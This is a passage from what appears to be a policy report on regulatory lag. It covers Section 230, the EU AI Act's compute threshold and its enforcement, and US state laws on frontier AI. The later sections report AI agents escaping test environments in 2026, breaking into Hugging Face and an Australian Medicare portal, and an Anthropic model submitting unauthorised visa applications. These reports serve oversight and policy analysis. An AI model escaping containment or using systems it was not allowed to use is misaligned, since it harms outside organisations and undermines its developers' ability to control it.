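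Leading AI companies, unlike many geneticists and embryo researchers, do not depend on government licences or grants. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a company to have a licence before it trains a model. The NIH could threaten to withdraw a scientist's grant, but the leading AI companies raise their own money and earn revenue from each new model. The scientists who signed the 1974 call for a pause mostly worked at universities and had no products to sell. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech only in 1976, after the pause had ended.

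AI also lacks the long lead time that made the 14-day rule so cheap. Suppose a legislature banned models with a time horizon 64 times as long as today's, which is six doublings away. If the horizon kept doubling every four and a half months, developers would reach the limit in

6 × 4.5 = 27 months.

Parliament took more than twice as long to turn the Warnock Report into law. At that rate of doubling, a legislature that wanted 25 years of warning would have to set its limit about 67 doublings ahead. Nobody can say what a model could do at that point, or whether the measure would still mean anything.

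## Social media and the liability law of 1996

The United States passed a law on online platforms in 1996, eight years before Facebook opened. Like the 14-day limit on embryo research, the law came well before the thing it ended up governing, but it protected companies from lawsuits instead of restricting them. People who want governments to act early on AI often cite social media as a warning. They usually overlook the 1996 law and say that lawmakers took an interest only when billions of people already depended on the platforms and it was too late to change much.

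### How platforms got their protection

In the early 1990s, American courts applied existing defamation law to online services. Under that law, a newspaper publisher can be liable for a defamatory statement without knowing that the paper contained it, while a bookseller is liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, what was in the book. In 1991, a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe like a bookseller because it did not review the material it carried.

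Its rival Prodigy did review material, using software to screen messages and "Board Leaders" to remove those that broke its guidelines. When an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. In 1995 a New York court decided that Prodigy's editorial control made it a publisher, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*. A company that tried to remove offensive messages therefore took on more legal risk than one that ignored them.

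Congress reversed that result in February 1996 with Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, no provider or user of an online service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Providers and users are also not liable for removing, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists several exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property. A company also remains liable for content it helped develop.

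The wider act was meant to protect children, and it punished people who sent them indecent material online. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down two of its main restrictions because they violated free speech, but the protection for companies remained in force.

A case about a hoax then made the protection very broad. Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. It gave buyers the name "Ken" and the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. He could not change his number because he ran a business from home. By his account, AOL promised to remove the message but refused to post a retraction, and new advertisements kept appearing. Within five days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

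Zeran argued that Section 230 protected AOL as a publisher but not as a distributor that knew about the hoax. Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online*. He reasoned that defamation law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher, so the protection covers both. He also thought liability after a complaint would defeat the purpose of the law. A service could be liable for leaving a message up but not for taking it down, so it would remove whatever anyone complained about.

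A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a service earns one cent from a message, and losing a defamation case would cost it $100,000. It gains by keeping the message only if its chance of losing is less than

0.01 / 100,000 = 1 in 10 million.

Almost any complaint would get the message removed. But Wilkinson's reading has the opposite defect, because a company isn't liable for keeping a message even when it knows the message is false. AOL therefore had no legal reason to hurry on Zeran's behalf. He could still have sued the person who posted the hoax, but nobody had identified that person.

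### Whether technology drives the law

Since 2000, European Union law has followed a rule that Wilkinson thought unworkable. The rule protects a company that hosts other people's content only if the company does not know the content is illegal, or removes it promptly after finding out.

The legal scholar Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, uses such differences to attack the idea that law lags behind technology. If a technology's features forced the law to change, she argues, the same technology should lead to much the same law everywhere. Patents on animals provide a cleaner comparison than the internet. The United States granted a patent on the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer. Canada's Supreme Court refused to allow the patent in 2002, although the two countries' patent laws were worded almost identically.

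Jones also finds lawyers who acted before a technology was common. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a right to privacy in 1890, partly because of the new Kodak cameras. A Kodak then cost $25, and developing a roll of film another $10, so few people owned one.

In *Law, Science, and Technology*, the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff writes that law shapes the conditions in which people develop technology, for example through patents and rules on liability for injuries. Section 230 was a legal choice that shaped social media in this way. If Facebook and YouTube had been liable for every defamatory post, they would have needed a huge number of editors, and a free service that published billions of unchecked posts might never have been profitable. The University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* also reject the common view of law as "a follower, not a leader".

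Values, technology and regulation can each change the other two, so there is no need to decide whether law or technology leads. Section 230 encouraged services on which anyone could publish immediately, and people came to expect that freedom. Later, worries about children led to age limits, which required platforms to build ways of checking a user's age. Privacy went through a similar process in Europe. Digital technology weakened the old idea of privacy as secrecy, but the data protection law of 2016 supported a different idea, that information should flow only where appropriate.

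This model describes what happened better than the image of a race between technology and regulation does. But it gives no dates and would fit almost any history, so it leaves open the original question about lag, which is how long regulation took to change after the technology did.

Jones's comparison also proves less than she claims. It shows that technology does not determine which law a country adopts, but two countries can adopt different laws and both be late. Europe made platforms liable once they knew about illegal content, yet the same American companies came to dominate there, and the EU still decided in 2022 that it needed new rules. Jasanoff does not seem to deny the delay either. According to a Times Higher Education review of her book *The Ethics of Invention*, she thinks legal protections usually lag behind new technology.

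### An early law that grew old

The better reply to Jones is that a law can be passed early and still be out of date when it matters most. Kaminski (2021) explains in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene* that lawmakers write a rule with a typical situation in mind and strike a balance that suits it. When people start using technology differently, the words of the rule may still apply, but the balance no longer suits the situation.

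In 1996, the typical case was a bulletin board where users posted messages, other users went to look for them, and the company decided whether to leave them up. A modern platform chooses which of millions of posts to show each person and often selects those likely to keep that person watching. Section 230 can cover both because somebody else wrote the posts. In a 2019 case about Facebook, the appeals judge Robert Katzmann complained that the law now protected activities "undreamt of in 1996".

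Legislators can fix a flawed early law quickly. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that Nevada passed a pioneering law on driverless cars at Google's request. It covered any car in which a computer did what a driver would normally do. Makers of luxury cars then realised that cars with self-parking or lane correction might need a special licence plate and a $10 million bond. Nevada repealed the law and started again within a year.

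Nevada's mistake hurt a few large companies, which noticed immediately and had lawyers to object. Section 230 mostly hurt scattered individuals like Zeran, while the companies that benefited from it became rich enough to defend it.

Politicians also disagreed about what was wrong with Section 230. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Department of Justice proposed reforms, and members of Congress introduced many bills. But as the Congressional Research Service explains, some bills would have pushed platforms to remove more material and others to remove less. A majority could therefore favor changing the law without agreeing on how. Many of the proposals also risked violating the constitutional right to free speech.

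### The revisions

Congress amended Section 230 in 1998, mainly to make services tell customers about parental controls. It first narrowed the protection in 2018, when it let victims and state prosecutors bring certain cases over sex trafficking. This exception may have been less necessary than it seemed, since Section 230 had never blocked federal prosecutions. Federal agents seized Backpage, Congress's main target, five days before the president signed the law.

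Other governments went further, and the table counts the years from Facebook's launch in February 2004.

| Law | Passed | Main duties took effect | Time since Facebook's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exception for sex trafficking | April 2018 | April 2018 | 14 years |
| EU Digital Services Act | October 2022 | August 2023 for the largest platforms | 19½ years |
| UK Online Safety Act | October 2023 | March 2025 for illegal content, July 2025 for the protection of children | 21 years |
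| Australian minimum age of 16 | November 2024 | December 2025 | almost 22 years |

The EU kept its old rule on liability but added duties about how platforms operate. The largest platforms must assess the risks their services create, reduce them, and pay for independent audits. Britain's law also requires companies to assess risks, and the regulator Ofcom can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Australia requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts, and does not punish the children or their parents.

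American courts have narrowed Section 230 more than Congress has. Lawyers increasingly argue that a company designed a dangerous product, regardless of what its users posted. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let parents sue Snapchat's owner over a feature that displayed a user's speed, after a high-speed crash killed three young men. The Congressional Research Service's shorter briefing, also called *Section 230*, describes the results of such claims as mixed.

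In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. A judge can still dismiss a weak case early, but if the judge refuses, the company usually has to go through a trial before it can appeal. The decision allowed thousands of lawsuits against social media companies to continue. Masnick and Beadon strongly criticise it in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt. They think the law's main value is in ending groundless cases before legal costs mount up. This is a serious concern for small websites, which might remove lawful posts to avoid a trial they cannot afford, but it is less persuasive for companies as large as Meta.

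Congress has acted on one narrow problem. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. The duty begins with a complaint, and Wilkinson thought rules of that kind would overwhelm online services.

Broader American bills were still pending in late 2026. One would require platforms to verify advertisers and would allow scam victims to sue, and Section 230 would not block its enforcement. Two members of the House introduced it in September, and it had not left committee by 29 October, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Can Congress do something to stop online scams?*. In November, some senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill, according to Mollenkamp (2026) in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, but Lau,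 Frame and colleagues (2026) suggested in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the states might move faster than Congress.

AI companies probably do not have the same protection. Section 230 covers information that someone else provided, and a company whose model writes an answer seems at least partly responsible for creating it. If courts agree, people harmed by a chatbot's answers can sue under ordinary liability law, which Zeran could not do. Social media is a weaker comparison for AI in this respect.

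### How strong the evidence of harm is

Whether these laws were late also depends on which harm they addressed. Nobody seriously disputes that people use platforms for fraud, threats and exchanging child abuse images. One of the main arguments for Australia's age limit was that social media damages teenagers' mental health, and researchers disagree about how much it does.

The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. This sounds negligible, but it might not be. It corresponds to a correlation of

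√0.004 ≈ 0.063.

If half of teenagers were heavy users and half were light users, the two groups' average depression symptoms would differ by about an eighth of a standard deviation. If symptoms followed a bell curve and 10% of light users had serious symptoms, about 12.4% of heavy users would have them. In a country with 10 million heavy users, that would be 240,000 extra teenagers with serious symptoms. But these cases would count as harm from social media only if using it caused the symptoms, and unhappy teenagers may just spend more time online.

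The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) found better evidence of causation. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so the economists could compare students who had it with students who did not yet. Mental health got worse after Facebook arrived. However, these students were mostly adults, and they used a much simpler website than the platforms teenagers use today.

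In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The same year, the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet conclude that it was sufficiently safe for them. Both statements can be true. A legislator who wanted proof of harm before restricting a product could reasonably have waited, while one who wanted proof of safety before children used it would have acted years earlier. Part of the delay was therefore due to disagreement about whether there was a problem, rather than slowness.

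But the disagreement lasted longer than it had to, because the companies held much of the evidence. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal research in which some teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Outside researchers could not check such findings against the company's records. The EU now requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data. A similar rule in 2010 would not have restricted anyone's speech, and legislators might have learned much sooner whether they needed to do more.

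## The EU AI Act and its training-compute threshold

Like the American liability law of 1996, the European Union's AI Act began as a response to an earlier kind of technology. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and the rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT were among the last the negotiators settled.

The Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments meet. The table gives the main dates, with intervals rounded to whole months.

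| Date | Step | Months since the proposal | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 | |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 | 0 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement | 32 | 12 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 | 20 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 51 | 32 |
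| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 | 44 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | 79 | 60 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems inside products | 87 | 68 |

Disagreement explains only part of the 44 months between ChatGPT's release and enforcement. Negotiators took 12 months to reach a deal, and the other 32 months came afterwards. Legal editing, final votes and publication took eight. The Act then gave companies 12 months to prepare, followed by 12 months in which they had duties but the Commission could not investigate or fine them.

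AI kept improving in the meantime. Over 32 months, METR's time horizon would grow about 24-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about 140-fold if it doubled every four and a half.

### A model without an intended purpose

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or keeps a machine from injuring people. For chatbots, the main duty was to inform people that they were talking to a machine, and most other software was subject to no new duties. A system's class depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use intended by its provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

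This works for a program that only ranks job applicants. But a large language model can rank applicants, translate a contract and write a poem, and its developer may not have intended any of these uses. Under the 2021 proposal, the developer might have had no duties at all, while a small recruitment agency that used the model to rank applicants would have been responsible for training data it had never seen.

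EU governments had started working on rules for general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT was released. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report of 22 November 2021, describes a new part of the draft for AI that people can use for many different purposes. A common explanation, however, is that ChatGPT forced legislators to address general-purpose models. The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes that these models were missing from the first draft and points to the rapid spread of generative AI.

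Slovenia wrote that draft while it was chairing the Council's meetings. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) explains that Article 52a of the draft treated systems for tasks such as translation or answering questions as having no intended purpose. This put them outside the Act unless somebody used them in a high-risk application. Anyone who gave such a system a specific purpose and sold it for that purpose would count as the provider.

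Governments had noticed general-purpose AI in 2021 and decided mostly to exempt it, because a developer may have little influence over what its customers do with a system. Customers have equally little influence over its training, however.

France took over the chair in 2022 and reversed the exemption. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes a May 2022 text that deleted Article 52a and gave developers some of the high-risk duties if others might use their systems in high-risk ways. The governments adopted a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. That position did not settle the duties for general-purpose AI, which the Commission would adapt later, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*.

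Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed separate requirements for "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products. By the end of November, France, Germany and Italy were refusing to support a compromise on these models, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*. The next negotiating session was planned for 6 December. The three governments preferred codes of conduct to binding duties, partly because they worried about the effect on European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

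The December deal created two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act also kept its older rules for particular uses.

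### How the threshold works

A model has systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. There was no agreed test for this in 2023, so legislators added training compute as a stand-in. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training at this scale cost tens of millions of euros, and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

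A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It can then argue that the model is an exception.

A standard approximation for the training computation of a large language model is

C = 6 × N × D.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

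A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁵, just above it. These two models would probably be almost equally capable, but only the second developer would have to assess systemic risks. Any numerical limit separates some cases that are nearly the same, as a speed limit does, so this alone is a weak objection.

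The main advantage of training compute as a measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. The number is also hard to dispute, whereas two laboratories can easily disagree about whether a model is dangerous. But according to a recital of the Act, a threshold should strongly predict a model's capabilities and the systemic risk that comes with them.

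President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold, requiring developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since used the same figure in their own laws on frontier models. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one. In effect, the EU aimed to cover the best models of 2023 and the American order the next generation.

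### Why the measure ages

Using more computation when a model answers does not change the total used to train it. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models write out intermediate steps before answering has greatly improved their results on difficult problems in mathematics, science and software engineering.

Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter. If the model with 100 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens to answer a question, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. If it writes a million tokens before answering, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁷, a thousand times as many. Its training total is 9 × 10²⁴ in both cases, so the law treats the two uses alike, although the model may solve problems with a million tokens that it cannot solve with 1,000.

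Distillation causes a different problem. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its answers to train a smaller "student". Suppose the teacher has 500 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the teacher generated.

| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
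| Training the student | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing one trillion tokens with the teacher | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

Under the Act's recitals, the compute used to generate training data counts toward the threshold, but the total is still less than a quarter of the threshold unless a regulator also adds the compute used to train the teacher model. The student model will normally be weaker than the teacher, but it may come close on some tasks, which could include dangerous ones.

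Training also becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 6 × 10²³ operations in 2028. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

The threshold can also cover too many models. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, and many of their models will be far behind the best. Raising the threshold would exempt these companies but miss more of the small, capable models, and lowering it would do the reverse, so no single number can fix both errors. Training compute is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it is a poor final test of which ones are dangerous.

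### What the Commission can change by itself

The legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. On 27 July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold in the official text was still 10²⁵.

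The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* lists some of the criteria, including the number of users, the quality and size of the training data, how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. A provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider. The Commission could use its power of designation for a distilled model or one that becomes much stronger when it has more time to answer. It seems not to have used this power, since neither its August 2026 announcement on enforcement nor its November account of the experts' work mentions any designation.

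A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". In *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year from August 2025, when it had few formal powers. But it did not appoint the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so this safeguard was missing for the first ten of the twelve months it was supposed to cover.

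The code of practice is the tool the Commission has clearly used. Published in July 2025, it translates the Act's general duties for model providers into practical measures, and the Commission can update it without going back to Parliament. On 18 July, only 15 days before the duties began, the Commission adopted guidelines on which companies they cover (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

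### Late standards and the amending law of 2026

The rules for high-risk uses had a different problem. They state duties in general terms, such as using suitable data or reaching an appropriate level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to turn these duties into tests a company can run. If a company follows an official standard, authorities presume that it complies with the law.

According to the progress report of November 2021, many governments found the high-risk requirements somewhat vague and asked for practical guidance. They thought the requirement for data to be complete and free of errors would be almost impossible to meet in most cases.

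In May 2023, while Parliament and the governments were still changing the text, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to start work. They missed their deadline of April 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, acknowledges that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their own authorities, but it does not explain why the standards were late. This was probably in part because standards committees work by consensus and had to settle questions the legislators had left open. How much bias a hiring program may have, for example, is a political judgement that engineers have no special authority to make.

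The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems, which cover areas such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for systems inside products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the law was proposed on 19 November 2025 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun. The EU took a little over eight months to postpone duties that had taken more than three years to enact.

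The Commission wanted a flexible date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the duties would have started six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards were ready. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. A flexible date would have prevented companies from facing duties without standards, but companies could not have planned for it. It would also have given anyone who wanted more delay a reason to slow the standards down. With fixed dates, the EU could again face duties without standards in 2027 if the standards are still missing.

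If a company lawfully sells a high-risk system before the new duties apply to that kind of system, it can keep selling units of the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

The same law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. The Council added these bans to the Commission's proposal in March 2026, and they took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Nine months is very fast for EU legislation. The harm was already visible, almost nobody defended it, and legislators could attach the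 bans to a law that had to pass before August.

### AI agents and the first enforcement steps

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running code or logging in to websites. The Act has no special category for agents and regulates them mainly through the models they run on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names agents among the tools that companies can build on a general-purpose model. It also lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

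This covers OpenAI's agents fairly well when they run on its own models. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the Commission, has been responsible since July 2026 for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. If another company builds the agent, its duties depend largely on what the agent is for, and a national authority usually supervises it. A recruitment agent of this kind will not face the high-risk duties until December 2027.

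The Act is harder to apply to agents that take actions during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape like this. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the Council's draft of November 2021 already exempted research.

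Some lawyers think the exemption settles the matter. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act starts to apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This position is awkward because a company has to take precautions against an escape before it happens, and on the official's reading the Act would apply only after those precautions had failed.

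People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a better argument, that the escapes may show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. This argument is most convincing when the company already sells a version of the same model, because its duty to assess that model's risks has begun. It is weaker for a prototype used only internally, and the leading companies' most capable systems are often such prototypes.

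The Commission's enforcement powers took effect about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It can now examine models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Her earlier *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The amending law calls for adequate staff at the AI Office but does not specify a number.

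The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told TVN24 that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Some of the companies were Chinese.

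In October, the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes. It had found the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The scientific panel helped write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

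In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore started to enforce the model rules but has not yet tested their reach in court.

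### Whether the Act came too early or too late

People who call the Act premature can point to the high-risk rules. Legislators imposed detailed duties before anyone had worked out how companies could show compliance, and then had to postpone those duties. In the amending law, they conceded that the burden was heavier than expected. They also softened a duty to train staff in using AI and narrowed the definition of a "safety component", whose original wording could have made too many products high-risk. Because the August 2026 deadline moved back 16 months, companies that had prepared for it spent money earlier than they needed to, which could make companies less willing to prepare for the next deadline.

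This criticism is much weaker for general-purpose models. Their providers mainly have to test, document and report, which gives regulators information they would need before writing stricter rules. A badly chosen threshold makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork or exempts others that should do it, but it does not stop anyone from releasing a model.

Critics who think the Act was too slow have a good case. Enforcement began 44 months after ChatGPT's release, and agents had broken into other organisations before the Commission had any power to act. But passing the law faster would not necessarily have helped, because the long negotiation gave governments time to change their minds. If Parliament had accepted the Slovenian text in early 2022, the Act would have covered AI years earlier but left out most of the duties that now apply to OpenAI and Anthropic.

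The delay after the agreement of December 2023 is harder to defend, especially the year in which companies had duties that nobody could enforce. If the Commission's powers had started in August 2025, when the duties did, the AI Office could have questioned OpenAI about its test environments 11 months before the attack on Hugging Face. It might not have asked the right questions. OpenAI might also have replied that testing was exempt, but then the dispute over that exemption would have started before an agent escaped.

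## United States law and the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Unlike the EU, the United States had no national law on frontier models when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Congress still had not passed one by December. A few states had passed their own laws. California's had been in force for six months by July, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

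### The state laws

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, keep a way to shut down their models, and hire an outside auditor every year. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

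A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who warn about such risks (CalMatters, 2025).

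The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU can fine a model provider 3%.

Companies largely decide what their frameworks contain. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill set no specific standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach on the grounds that companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design precautions and then checks their claims. The resulting evidence can inform stricter rules later, although the state can only check what it learns about.

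New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits, starting in 2028.

### How long each step took

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally accessed Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. The table shows what followed and whether the length of each interval depended mainly on detection, disclosure or politics.

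| Date | Step | Days since 11 July | Days since the previous step | Interval mainly set by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | 5 | 5 | Detection |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 9 | 4 | Detection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this | 10 | 1 | Disclosure |
| 10 August | California legislators hold a hearing | 30 | 20 | Politics |
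| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 46 | 16 | Disclosure |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | up to 62 | up to 16 | Politics |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | 80 | at least 18 | Politics |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an investigation | 81 | 1 | Disclosure |

The two companies handled most of the early response. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. OpenAI publicly announced the link within a day of identifying its agents. The Accord followed 70 days after that announcement.

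The last date in the table is when the public learned of the FTC's investigation, which had begun earlier. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) says that the New York Post, which broke the story, described the investigation as months old.

OpenAI's nine days also depend on the date from which they are counted. Mission Local reports that the company had noticed irregular activity in May. If this was an early sign of the same problem, OpenAI had at least 41 days' warning before the attack. The August reports do not establish whether it was, because METR and Redwood Research, another AI research centre, agreed to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

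News of other incidents took much longer to reach the people affected. On 18 June, AI agents gained unauthorised access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned about it on 10 September, 84 days later. Those dates alone don't show whether the developer was slow to notice the access or slow to report it.

A case at Anthropic separates the two delays more clearly. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of the company's models used a public form to submit a US visa application in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered these and other incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. Detection took almost four months for the first application and at least three weeks for the others, and disclosure took another one to two weeks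 or so. The delay did little harm because the department had not processed any of the applications. But a rule requiring a report within 15 days of discovery would have saved hardly any time, because most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the applications.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

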